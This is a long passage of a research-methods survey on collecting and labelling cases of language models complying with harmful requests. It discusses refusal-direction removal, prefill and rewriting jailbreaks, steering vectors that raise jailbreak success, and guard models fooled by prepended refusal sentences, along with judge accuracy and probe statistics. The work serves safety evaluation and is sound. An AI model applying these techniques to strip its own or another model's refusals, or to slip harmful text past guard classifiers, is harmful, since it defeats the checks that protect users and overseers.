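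Sometimes a developer's own training produces the altered model. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how OLMo 2 7B began, during preference training, to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. Researchers can compare copies saved before and after this stage on identical plain requests to explain how it weakened refusal. The change comes from a normal stage of training rather than something the researchers added. However, few developers publish their intermediate copies.

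### Base models

A base model has been through pretraining but not safety tuning. If it continues a harmful request with harmful text, the result isn't an example of a safety failure, because the model was never trained to refuse. Researchers can use base models to study which behaviors existed before safety tuning.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, compared base, chat and refusal-removed versions of two small Qwen models. The method finds **c**, the direction along which the hidden states of 200 safe prompts vary most, and measures the angle between **c** and the hidden state of a new prompt:

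$$\theta(x)=\arccos\left(\frac{h(x)\cdot\mathbf{c}}{\lVert h(x)\rVert}\right)$$

Prompts with unusual angles count as suspicious. All six versions ranked harmful prompts above ordinary ones, with scores between 0.937 and 0.964. The base models scored slightly higher than the chat models.

Whatever the method detects was therefore present before safety tuning and remained after refusal was removed. The method may be detecting more than harm, because the harmful prompts all came from one collection and could be similar in form. That similarity could explain why their angles varied about a tenth as much as those of ordinary prompts, and why all six versions separated them perfectly from harmless prompts with alarming wording.

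### Interventions on hidden states

Researchers can also weaken refusal by changing hidden states as the model runs, or by making an equivalent permanent change to the weights. The best-known case is Arditi and colleagues' removal of the refusal direction, which requires no new training text and targets one feature.

Some evidence suggests that this leaves other knowledge in place. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that probes for moral content remained 100 per cent accurate after the direction was removed from three models. On a set of borderline and harmful requests, refusals fell from 25 per cent to zero, while scores on a test of moral judgement differed by only two points. But a probe that is perfect before and after can't reveal a modest loss, and few refusals had to disappear because the starting rate was low.

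Other interventions have affected more than the behaviours they are named for. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) added vectors for three behaviours unrelated to harmful requests (accepting correction, seeking power and describing oneself as self-aware). The table shows the average success rate of a set of jailbreaks before and after they added the vectors. For the last column, they first removed the refusal direction from the vectors.

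| Model | No intervention | Unrelated behaviour added | Added without its refusal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% |

Removing the component that overlapped with the refusal direction left most of the rise in place in every model. The overlap therefore cannot explain most of the rise, and refusal must also depend on features outside the standard direction. An intervention that removes only this direction may leave other parts of refusal active and may disturb behaviours that nobody measured.

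Altered models also yield fewer harmful examples than the fall in refusals suggests, because some replies that aren't refusals aren't harmful either. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) tested 42 altered models on 972 harmful prompts ("abliteration" is a common name for refusal removal). One classifier judged 48 to 89 per cent of the non-refusals harmful, depending on the model, and another judged 16 to 76 per cent harmful. At these rates, a model that answered 900 of the prompts might supply about 140 to 800 harmful examples.

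Researchers can use interventions to test what a direction causes and to measure how a model represents a harmful reply while generating it, as in *HARC*. But explanations based on the resulting examples can be circular. If a researcher erases the refusal direction to obtain compliance and then finds little of that direction in the compliant examples, the finding only confirms that the erasure worked.

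### Own and borrowed responses

A researcher who has no harmful replies from the studied model can borrow them from another model, a person or a published dataset. Borrowed responses are called off-policy data, while text that the studied model generated itself is called on-policy data. The researcher places a borrowed response after the request, as though the studied model had written it, and records the hidden states as the model processes each token.

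Borrowed text comes after the request, so it does not affect the request's hidden states. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) relies on this in a study of prefills, which are openings that someone else writes for the model's reply. Harmful requests that the models complied with after a prefill scored 0.975 for harm, and the refused ones scored 0.966. These similar scores don't show that the models recognised harm while complying, because the two groups contained almost the same requests and the prefill could not change their hidden states. The refused group consisted of the same harmful requests without the prefill, and at most 5 in 100 were still refused when it was added. The paper acknowledges that this result holds by construction.

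From the first token of the reply onwards, borrowed text does make a difference. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models read one another's replies to 20 prompts. They measured each model's uncertainty about the next token as entropy,

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v$$

where *p<sub>v</sub>* is the probability of token *v*. If two tokens are equally likely, *H* is 0.69, and if one has a probability of 0.9 it falls to 0.33. Every model was less uncertain when reading its own replies than when reading any other model's. The gap was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 at about 70 billion.

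When Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced a large model's replies with a smaller model's in the same format, the hidden-state patterns that tracked uncertainty and surprise also moved to nearly perpendicular directions. If a study pairs a model's own refusals with borrowed harmful answers, a probe could therefore separate the two groups by their source without detecting compliance.

Some models can also recognise inserted text when asked. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used 1,527 two-option questions, such as whether the model prefers independent or blockbuster games, and kept those on which a model's preference was stable across seven wordings. Text arguing for the other option was then inserted. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35 per cent of these insertions, depending on where the text appeared, and never identified its own text as inserted.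 It often returned to its usual preference without identifying the insertion, so asking a model whether text was inserted is not a reliable way to check whether borrowed text has affected it. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether the model recognised the insertion, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual choice. Harmful text inserted into a safety-tuned model's reply is likely to differ from the model's own text in both style and preference.

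Kirch and colleagues (2025) studied how well probes trained on borrowed text carry over to a model's own behaviour. This depends partly on what the probes learn to detect. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes that detect deliberate underperformance, flattery and bias. Filtering out words that gave the behaviour away lowered the probes' ranking scores by 8 to 38 points out of 100. Probes trained on borrowed harmful replies that open with eager agreement could similarly learn to detect that wording rather than harmful compliance.

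Borrowed text can be used to study how a model represents harmful content that it reads, or to build a first version of a monitor for such content. A study of why the model complied needs the model's own responses. When borrowed text is used, the harmful replies, refusals and harmless answers should all come from the same source, so that the label doesn't depend on who wrote the text. Comparing a probe trained on the model's hidden states with a classifier that uses only the text shows how much the hidden states add. If the monitor is meant to catch the model's own harmful replies, the final test should include at least some of them, even if there are too few for training.

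### A dataset of mixed demonstrations

Dai and Patel (2026) made several of these choices when they built the dataset for *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* They wanted to know how example exchanges earlier in a conversation affect a model's reply to a new harmful request. They started with RedTeam-2K, a public collection of about 2,000 harmful requests, and used GPT-OSS-120B to keep only the explicitly harmful ones. The final set had 1,492 demonstrations, each a harmful request with a compliant response.

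A version of GPT-OSS-20B altered to remove its refusals wrote the responses to both the harmful and the harmless requests. For three of the four models tested, all the responses therefore came from a different model. The fourth was the ordinary GPT-OSS-20B, so its responses came from an altered copy of itself. Dai and Patel filtered the requests but do not describe a similar check that the responses to harmful requests gave harmful help. The varying yields from refusal removal suggest that some may not have.

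GPT-OSS-120B also turned each of the 1,492 requests into a safe one with a similar sentence structure. For example, a request for instructions on building a bomb became one for building a PC. The researchers shortened the safe exchanges to match the length of the harmful ones. Two other harmless sets contained general conversation and innocent questions that sound unsafe.

They then varied the numbers of harmful demonstrations, *N<sub>h</sub>*, and harmless ones, *N<sub>b</sub>*, and modelled the probability *P* that the model would comply with a new harmful request:

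$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\beta_1\ln(N_h+1)+\beta_2\ln(N_b+1)$$

A negative *β*<sub>2</sub> means that harmless demonstrations make harmful compliance less likely. It was −0.20 for Gemma 4 31B and −0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B. At −0.20, including 31 harmless demonstrations instead of none halves the odds of compliance. OLMo 3.1 32B showed no significant effect, and GPT-OSS-20B showed a very small one in the opposite direction (0.03).

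The models were therefore not simply learning that the assistant answers everything. The other three models showed the same trends with the safe rewrites and the innocent questions, so differences in length or topic are an unlikely explanation. GPT-OSS-20B hardly responded to demonstrations of any kind. A copy of OLMo from before preference training did become more compliant after harmless demonstrations (0.09), but the effect disappeared after that training. This evidence comes from one model's training history.

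Dai and Patel counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as compliance, and found that Llama 3.1 8B complied with 33.8 per cent of harmful requests before it saw any demonstrations. Cao and colleagues found a rate of 0.7 per cent for the same model, but they used different requests and didn't count lectures, safe alternatives or incoherent text as compliance.

Dai and Patel did not release the 1,492 demonstrations, so other researchers can't reuse them. Cao and colleagues published their probes and labels but withheld the models' answers to harmful requests. A researcher who wants to borrow responses may have to generate them with an altered model, which adds that model's style and gaps to the data.

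### Harmless stand-ins

A stand-in replaces harm with an arbitrary rule. A researcher might train a model to decline every question about cheese, then train a copy to answer questions about goat's cheese while still declining the rest. The copy complies in one harmless test domain, and the researcher knows exactly which training caused it. The researcher can produce thousands of examples in all four groups, and anyone may publish them.

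This is a good way to check a method before using it on scarce data. A probe meant to separate the topic of a request from the decision to answer should be able to do so for cheese, where the correct labels are certain. The researcher can also discard most of the examples to see how few the method needs.

The limits come from how the model learned the rule. Pretraining text contains a lot about why people object to poisoning someone and almost nothing about why an assistant should avoid cheese. The cheese model may have a direction for declining, but its training gives it no basis for representing cheese as harmful, so researchers can't use it to study how judgements of harm lead to refusal. Narrow training can also leave a stronger and simpler trace in the hidden states than ordinary safety tuning does, which would make the method look better than it is.

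Training on a harmless subject can also weaken a model's refusals. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, training on maths problems left refusal largely intact in most models but raised harmful compliance in OLMo 2 13B by 23 to 35 points. Anyone who trains a stand-in should therefore test how it responds to real harmful requests before and after training.

Wang and colleagues used preference questions as a stand-in for harmful text, because a model might reject harmful inserted text for being harmful. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88 per cent of inserted transcripts in which an assistant behaved badly, far more than the 9 to 35 per cent for preferences. Some of the gap may reflect a tendency to disown bad behaviour even when it is the model's own. Wang and colleagues couldn't measure that tendency, because they had no transcripts of the model itself behaving badly.

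### Matching the source to the question

| Research question | Source of examples | Main threat to validity |
|---|---|---|
| What harmful help could a model give if it didn't refuse? | Helpful-only version from the developer | Unknown differences in training from the released model |
| Does a model still represent a request as harmful when it refuses less? | Lightly tuned version, compared with the original | The tuning may have changed how the model represents harm |
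| Did the distinction between harmful and harmless requests exist before safety tuning? | Base and chat versions of one model | Harmful and harmless requests may differ in wording |
| How does a stage of training weaken refusal? | Saved copies from before and after that stage | Other changes from the same training |
| Can a direction produce or prevent refusal? | Intervention on hidden states | Side effects, and circular explanations of the resulting compliance |
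| How does a model represent harmful text in a reply? | Borrowed responses in every group | Cues from style and authorship |
| Can an analysis method find a cause that is already known? | Harmless stand-in, such as refusal of an arbitrary topic | The result may not apply to real harm |
| Why did an intact model's refusal fail? | The model's own responses to plain requests, or to jailbreaks with matched controls | Few examples, and the effects of any text added to the request |

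## Deciding whether a response counts as harmful compliance

The procedure for deciding whether a reply counts as harmful compliance has five steps: confirming that the request is harmful, looking for a refusal, checking that the reply addresses the original request, grading how much real help it gives, and sending doubtful cases to human reviewers. The steps are the same whether the reply comes from a plain request, a jailbreak or an altered model. Skipping one usually means that some replies are wrongly counted as harmful compliance.

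### Checking the request and the reply

Helping with a harmless request isn't a safety failure, so researchers need to label the request before they label the reply. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) started with 390 requests from SORRY-Bench and kept the 296 that were clearly harmful. It dropped the other 94: 29 also had legitimate uses, 33 broke only a usage policy, and 32 weren't harmful.

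Some requests can't yield a clear example because they have no answer. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found a question in an older collection about whether "these symptoms" meant cancer, with no symptoms listed. They also found a request for classified information about nuclear weapons. A vague reply to either may only mean that the model lacks the information to answer.

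The next step is to look for a refusal, which may not contain a stock phrase. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) separates explicit refusals from implicit ones, which a reader has to infer. It also records the stated reason, such as a lack of ability, a policy or an ethical objection. This helps researchers who study refusal, because a refusal that cites an inability to browse the web isn't evidence that the model classified the request as harmful.

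*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* counts a reply as harmful compliance if it provides harmful help, even if it also contains a warning or refusal. Timm and colleagues use the same rule in the labelling instructions they wrote for FAR.AI's jailbreak test. Their instructions also cover the opposite case, in which a reply opens with eager agreement but never provides the harmful content.

The labeller then compares the reply with the original request, as Karne did for requests with softened wording, because a jailbreak can distort a request so much that the model answers a different one. Timm and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure if the model supplied a different kind of attack tool from the one requested, even though the reply was harmful.

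### Between refusal and compliance

Many replies fall between declining and helping. The table shows how a model might respond to the earlier request for ten café reviews by made-up customers.

| Category | What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines, with or without a reason | Declines to invent customers |
| Deflection | Neither declines nor does the task | Explains why honest reviews matter |
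| Harmless reinterpretation | Does a safe task that resembles the original | Writes a card inviting real customers to leave reviews |
| Agreement without substance | Accepts but gives nothing usable | Promises ten reviews, then lists the qualities of a good café |
| Incoherence | Gives garbled, repetitive or off-topic text | Repeats the café's name |
| Partial help | Supplies some of what the user asked for, perhaps with warnings | Writes three of the ten reviews |
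| Full help | Does the task | Writes all ten |

Studies separate compliance from refusal at different points, and they use "partial compliance" in conflicting ways. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) uses the term for general information that nobody could act on, and counts it as a form of refusal. The judge's instructions in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) use it for replies that include harmful details, and count them as compliance. Cao and colleagues also counted any substantive attempt at the task as compliance, even a partial one with disclaimers.

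Suppose 10 of 100 replies help fully, 15 give some harmful details, 25 discuss the subject without giving anything usable, and 50 are refusals. The compliance rate is 10 per cent if only full help counts, 25 per cent if some harmful details are enough, and 50 per cent if everything except a refusal counts. Chouldechova and colleagues demand that researchers define success before they report a rate, and the same requirement applies here.

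For a study of hidden states, it is safest to keep all seven labels and compare only the clear cases. A deflection may result from a refusal to help or a failure to understand the question, so adding deflections to the harmful-refused group could mix two causes. The unclear replies should still be included in the totals. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* keeps repetitive and uncertain replies in the denominator but counts them as neither refusal nor compliance, so its refusal and compliance rates may not add up to 100 per cent.

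How much of each answer a judge reads also matters. Cao and colleagues gave two language-model judges only the first 1,500 characters, which is usually enough to recognise a refusal but could leave out harmful details that come later.

### Why the absence of refusal isn't enough

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) gave 200 unsafe requests, eight times each, to the base model Olmo 3 7B and varied the first few words of its reply. They then used WildGuard, one of the text classifiers (or guard models) that Karne tested, to label refusal and harm separately, which makes the two labels easy to compare.

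| Opening supplied | Refused | Harmful | Share of non-refusals judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 27.3% | 62% |
| Casual agreement | 38.2% | 42.5% | 69% |
| Start of a worked solution | 81.9% | 0.2% | 1% |

When no opening was supplied, counting every non-refusal as compliance would give a rate of 43.7 per cent instead of 27.3. The relative error is far larger in the last row, where about 290 of the 1,600 replies weren't refusals but only about three were harmful. The ratio between the two measures varies too much across conditions for a single correction factor to work.

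Even WildGuard's harmful label overstates compliance. WildGuard has no category for partial compliance, and Wang and colleagues note that the label also covers replies that only begin to comply or that repeat the request. The opening with the highest share of non-refusals judged harmful, 89 per cent, often led the model to turn the request into a question, so some of those replies may have contained no help. These replies come from a base model, but the same judging problem arises with safety-tuned models.

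### Guard models that trust a refusal phrase

A guard model can also make the opposite mistake and miss harmful help that comes with an apology. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the guards' training data. WildGuardMix, WildGuard's training set, has 21,286 replies to harmful requests, and all 10,651 refusals among them are labeled "unharmful". A guard trained on this data never sees a harmful reply that also contains a refusal, so it can learn to treat refusal wording as proof of safety.

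To test this, the researchers added a refusal sentence to the start of 282 harmful replies and left the rest unchanged. WildGuard had classified 67.4 per cent of the original replies as harmful. At least one of three refusal sentences changed its verdict to unharmful for 37.7 per cent of all the replies, which is more than half of those it had classified correctly. Three control sentences that didn't express refusal changed the verdict for only 0.7 per cent of the replies.

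Other guards were misled less often, at rates of 16.0 per cent for GuardReasoner 8B, 6.4 for Llama Guard 3 8B and 6.0 for Qwen3Guard 8B. Two guards trained on data with a wider range of safe replies had rates of 5.6 and 4.9 per cent, close to their rates with the control sentences. This supports the training-data explanation, although the guards also differ in other ways. When Feng and colleagues switched off a small set of internal components in seven guards, the average rate fell from 16.4 to 3.4 per cent, with little effect on the guards' ordinary performance.

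Refusal and harm labels from the same guard are not independent evidence. When a refusal sentence reversed WildGuard's harm label, it also changed the refusal label in 61.6 per cent of cases. This problem also affects the base-model results, because the text WildGuard classified included the supplied opening of each reply. One opening was an apology, and WildGuard labelled only seven of the replies that began with it as non-refusals, none of them harmful. The apology may partly explain these labels.

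### StrongREJECT and its successors

Early jailbreak studies often searched replies for stock refusal phrases and counted every reply without one as a success. In 2024, Souly and colleagues showed how much this inflated the results. They tried to reproduce an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic, which had a reported 43 per cent success rate against GPT-4, and found that the replies were mostly empty or incoherent.

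They then had five people rate 1,361 replies to jailbreak attempts, and compared the median ratings with those of automatic judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overrated replies by 0.484 on average. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, with a rank correlation of −0.394 between its ranking and the human one.

Their replacement, StrongREJECT, consists of 313 questions and an automatic grader. The grader first decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is:

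$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does a reply that agrees but offers nothing specific or convincing. Because the formula averages the two ratings, a detailed but unconvincing reply can still get a middling score. For example, a reply rated 0.75 for specificity and 0.25 for how convincing it is scores 0.5. Researchers should therefore keep the separate ratings. StrongREJECT's average error was 0.012, compared with 0.013 for HarmBench, a classifier released at about the same time.

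Researchers still use StrongREJECT, usually with a newer language model as the grader. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared it with five other judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. StrongREJECT came second on both, with accuracies of 89.5 and 93.0 per cent. JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions and grades them separately, came first with 92.3 and 95.2 per cent. Mu ran both methods on a model without the usual restrictions so that the grader would not refuse to read harmful text.

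Accuracy can make a judge look better than it is when few replies are successful jailbreaks. The second set contained 330 replies, none of them refusals, and people had labelled only 73 as successful jailbreaks. A judge that labelled every reply unsuccessful would have been 78 per cent accurate. JailbreakBench's judge reached 85.5 per cent, but only 64.7 per cent of the 85 replies it flagged were successful jailbreaks, so about 30 were false alarms.

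Other evaluations found much larger errors. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 human-labelled replies. A dedicated classifier caught 97.4 per cent of the harmful ones, while three general chat models caught between 6 and 65 per cent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concluded that judges do no better than chance, on average, when attacks and models change the kind of text they grade, and attributed some reported improvements in attacks to judge error. Mu's test used replies from older models such as Vicuna and GPT-4o mini under well-known attacks, so the 90 per cent accuracy may not hold for a new model or attack.

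### The jailbreak tax

A detailed and convincing answer can still be wrong, and few judges can tell. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse mathematics or biology questions, applied eight kinds of jailbreak and checked whether the resulting answers were correct. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

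$$\text{tax}=\frac{\text{original accuracy}-\text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The second accuracy covers only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so a jailbreak that often fails isn't penalised twice. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. One jailbreak that rewrites the request had a tax of 91 per cent on these problems, so only about 8 per cent of the answers it obtained were correct. The highest tax across all the tests was 92 per cent.

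How often a jailbreak worked had no clear relation to how much it reduced the model's accuracy. Showing the model many example answers, or fine-tuning it to answer again, left accuracy largely intact, so the models' artificial refusals can't explain the accuracy lost under other jailbreaks. A jailbreak that rewrites the question can also change the problem, and an answer marked wrong may then be correct for the rewritten version.

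The researchers also tested real safety training by rewording mathematics problems to mention dangerous subjects. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8 per cent of them. Two rewriting jailbreaks obtained answers in more than 99 per cent of cases, but accuracy fell by up to 26 per cent compared with problems reworded to mention unusual but harmless subjects such as unicorns.

Jailbreaking reduces performance less in more capable models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured an average loss of 33.1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 7.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort.

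Whether a wrong answer to a harmful request counts as harmful compliance depends on the study. Researchers estimating danger should exclude it, because bad instructions give little help, but those studying refusal have a reason to keep it, because the model still did not refuse. Recording separately whether the model tried to help and how good its answer was lets both groups use the same data and keeps failed attempts from being counted as refusals.

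### Checking the judge against people

In a careful audit of its own graders, FAR.AI used a separate automatic grader to score each of the test's three conditions from 0 to 1. A reply had to score at least 0.75 for compliance and for relevance to the original request, and at least 0.5 for the share of the listed harmful details it included. Timm and colleagues set the last threshold lower because the lists were broad and a reply could be harmful without covering everything on them.

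Five members of FAR.AI's team labelled 600 replies after practising on ten shared examples and discussing their disagreements. They weren't experts in the subjects, so they judged whether an answer was specific and consistent enough for an expert to check, rather than whether its technical content was correct.

Two people labelled a fifth of the replies independently, and their agreement, measured as Cohen's kappa, was 0.80. Kappa removes the agreement that would occur by chance:

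$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. The correction is important when successes are rare. Two people who each picked 5.9 per cent of replies at random would agree on 89 per cent of them, but their kappa would be about zero.

The graders and the human labels disagreed on 84 replies. The team labelled these again without seeing either verdict and changed 18 of the human labels. After this review, the graders' miss rate was the 23.6 per cent mentioned earlier, and they had wrongly accepted 2.3 per cent of the failures. The graders did worst on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

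| Error on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 4 of 87 failures | 4.6% | 1.8–11.2% |
| False negatives | 21 of 85 successes | 24.7% | 16.8–34.8% |

A reply had to satisfy all three graders, which helps explain why they missed many successes but accepted few failures. That trade-off is reasonable for someone who wants clean examples. But the review covered only disagreements, so it couldn't find replies that both the graders and the first labeller got wrong.

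Human labellers also make mistakes, and these matter when successes are rare. In a random sample of 100 replies from GPT-5.5, the first labellers marked five as successful jailbreaks, but a second review rejected all five. The graders had flagged two other replies, which were also failures. The sample contained no successful jailbreaks, but a researcher using either set of labels alone would have collected false examples.

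### How many labels are right

The share of flagged replies that are genuine is called precision. It depends on the judge's error rates and on the true yield, *y*:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{y\,(1-\text{FNR})}{y\,(1-\text{FNR})+(1-y)\,\text{FPR}}$$

FNR is the false-negative rate and FPR the false-positive rate. As an illustration, take the graders' error rates on Gemini 3.1 Pro and a true yield of 5.9 per cent, which is close to Gray Swan's success rates against Gemini 4 Neon:

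$$\frac{0.059\times0.753}{0.059\times0.753+0.941\times0.046}\approx0.51$$

Of 1,000 replies, 59 would be genuine examples of harmful compliance. The graders would find about 44 of them and wrongly flag about 43 of the other 941, so about half of the replies labelled harmful-accepted would be mislabelled. In FAR.AI's audit, 64 of the 68 Gemini replies that the graders flagged were genuine examples. This share was higher because about half of all the audited replies were genuine examples.

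Most of the uncertainty in precision comes from the false-positive rate. Precision falls from 72 to 30 per cent across the 95 per cent interval for that rate, but only from 53 to 47 per cent across the interval for the false-negative rate.

These error rates may not apply to a new study. FAR.AI chose its Gemini and Grok replies so that the graders had accepted about half of them. This selection puts more accepted replies into the sample, including false positives. In an unselected set with few successes, the false-positive rate could be lower and the false-negative rate higher. Researchers should therefore measure the judge's errors on replies from their own study.

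A second judge can remove most of the false alarms if its errors are independent of the first judge's. The table assumes that both judges have the same error rates and that a reply counts as harmful compliance only if both classify it that way.

| Labelling rule | Genuine examples kept | False examples kept | Precision | Genuine examples missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 44 | 43 | 51% | 15 |
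| Two judges with independent errors | 33 | 2 | 94% | 26 |
| Two judges, the second repeating half of the first's false alarms | 33 | 22 | 61% | 26 |

The last row is more realistic for two similar language models, since both may accept the same confident but empty replies. A better second check uses a different method, such as a list of required details or a human reader. At these rates, one judge would flag fewer than 90 replies per 1,000, and a person could read them all and keep all 44 genuine ones. Also reading a random sample of the rejected replies shows roughly how many examples the judge missed and what kind they were.

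*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends correcting published success rates for the judge's precision. In this illustration, the judge would report a success rate of 8.8 per cent, and the correction would lower it to 4.4 per cent, which is too low because it leaves out the successes the judge missed. Dividing 4.4 by the share of successes the judge catches gives the true rate of 5.9 per cent. But no correction to the rate can identify which of the labelled examples are false, which researchers need to know when they study hidden states.

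### How a probe learns the judge's habits

Judges make errors in patterns, and a probe trained on their labels can learn those patterns. Random errors would mostly make the groups harder to tell apart. Suppose a judge labels harmful replies as safe whenever they begin with an apology. A probe that reads the hidden states during the reply can then match many of the labels by detecting apologies, whether or not the model went on to help.

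A probe given only the request has no access to the apology in the response, but it can learn which requests the judge tends to get wrong. FAR.AI's graders missed 33.3 per cent of the genuine successes in biology and 11.4 per cent in cyber. If each subject had 100 genuine successes, the graders would label about 67 correctly in biology and 89 in cyber. The probe could then improve its score by treating biology as a sign of refusal, even though the model had complied equally often in both subjects.

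Testing the probe on more labels from the same judge would hide the problem. In the illustration with 1,000 replies, a probe that detected genuine compliance perfectly would appear to make 58 errors, one for each of the judge's 43 false alarms and 15 misses, while a probe that copied the judge would appear to make none. The test set therefore needs labels from people who don't know the judge's verdict or the probe's prediction. The most informative replies are those on which the people and the judge disagree, because a probe that matches the judge's labels on those replies has probably learned to imitate the judge.

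## Analysing a small and unbalanced sample

Even if every label is correct, a study may end up with a few dozen replies that comply with a harmful request and hundreds of refusals. Xu's 2026 Dartmouth College thesis, *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, used a sample like this and reported enough counts for readers to check what the scores mean.

### A study with 47 harmful-accepted replies

Xu asked whether a model's hidden states differ between refusing a harmful request and complying with it. The study used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model, and 800 harmful requests from public collections, each with a learned suffix. It also used 800 harmless requests without suffixes. The model generated only a short opening for each reply.

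A reply to a harmful request counted as harmful-accepted if Llama Guard flagged it as unsafe and a separate detector found no refusal. It counted as harmful-refused if the detector found a refusal and Llama Guard did not flag it. Only one of the 800 replies fitted neither label. Xu used about 70 per cent of each group for training and kept the rest for testing.

| Group | Training | Test | Total |
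|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-refused | 526 | 226 | 752 |
| Harmful-accepted | 33 | 14 | 47 |
| Harmless-accepted | 527 | 226 | 753 |

For each reply, Xu averaged the hidden states of the first eight tokens at every layer. To place a new reply *z*, Xu took the five closest training replies in each group *C* and averaged their distances:

$$d(z,C)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\lVert z-z_i^{C}\rVert$$

The detector scores a reply by subtracting its distance to the harmful-accepted group from its distance to the harmful-refused group, so a higher score suggests compliance. Xu read the hidden states at layer 9, where the groups were furthest apart relative to their spread, and chose that layer using only the training data.

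Xu concluded that early hidden states help to distinguish refusal from compliance. Xu also lists the small number of harmful-accepted replies as a limitation, takes this as a sign that harmful compliance is hard to elicit reliably, and calls for stronger elicitation methods. More examples would help, but the existing scores also need careful interpretation.

### What the scores imply

The detector was 88.3 per cent accurate on the 240 harmful test requests. A program that always predicted refusal would get 226 of them right, or 94.2 per cent.

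Xu also reported an F1 score of 0.481. F1 combines precision and recall, and in terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) it is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP}+\text{FP}+\text{FN}}$$

An accuracy of 88.3 per cent means that false positives and false negatives add up to 28. With 28 errors, F1 is 0.481 only if there are 13 true positives, and the remaining counts follow.

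| | Detector predicts compliance | Detector predicts refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-accepted (14) | 13 | 1 |
| Harmful-refused (226) | 27 | 199 |

The detector therefore missed only one case of compliance, but just 13 of the 40 replies it flagged were compliant, a precision of 32.5 per cent. Averaging its accuracy on compliant replies and on refusals gives 90.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for always predicting refusal. This average is a fairer summary than overall accuracy because it gives the two groups equal weight, regardless of their size.

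The highest score in the thesis is an AUROC of 0.960. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful-accepted reply scores above a randomly chosen refusal. Guessing gives 0.5. At 0.960, about 4 per cent of the refusals rank above a harmful-accepted reply on average. That is about nine of the 226 refusals, and there are only 14 harmful-accepted replies, so precision can be poor even when the ranking is very good.

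With the same error rates, the detector's precision would be 89 per cent if half the replies in the sample were harmful-accepted, but only 7 per cent if one in a hundred were.

AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises precision over all thresholds, so it reflects the balance of the groups. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating image analysis, explains that a random classifier's average precision equals the share of positive cases. Xu's AUPRC of 0.587 should therefore be compared with that share, 0.058, not 0.5, and is about ten times what random guessing would score. The guide's simulation of a rare class has an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32, so a gap like Xu's between the two measures is normal.

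Xu attributed the lower AUPRC to the wide scatter of the harmful-accepted replies. The scatter may well have worsened the ranking, but the imbalance alone is enough to lower precision from 89 to 32.5 per cent.

Researchers should report both AUROC and AUPRC, along with the base rate and the four counts. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that AUPRC is not generally the better measure for unbalanced data and can favour improvements in subgroups with more positive cases. For example, if a model complies more often with cyber requests than with biology requests, a detector could raise its AUPRC mainly by improving on cyber.

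Xu also did not compare against a text-only classifier, which might be able to identify a refusal from its opening words alone. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, ran a simple word classifier on 14 public safety datasets and found AUROCs from 0.70 to 1.00.

### Intervals for small counts

Xu also intervened while the model generated its replies, adding a vector that pointed from the average harmful-accepted state to the average harmful-refused one. At the chosen strength, 11 of the 14 test requests that the model had answered no longer produced a harmful-accepted reply, and all 50 harmless test requests still got a normal answer.

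The textbook 95 per cent interval for a share *p̂* of *n* cases is

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

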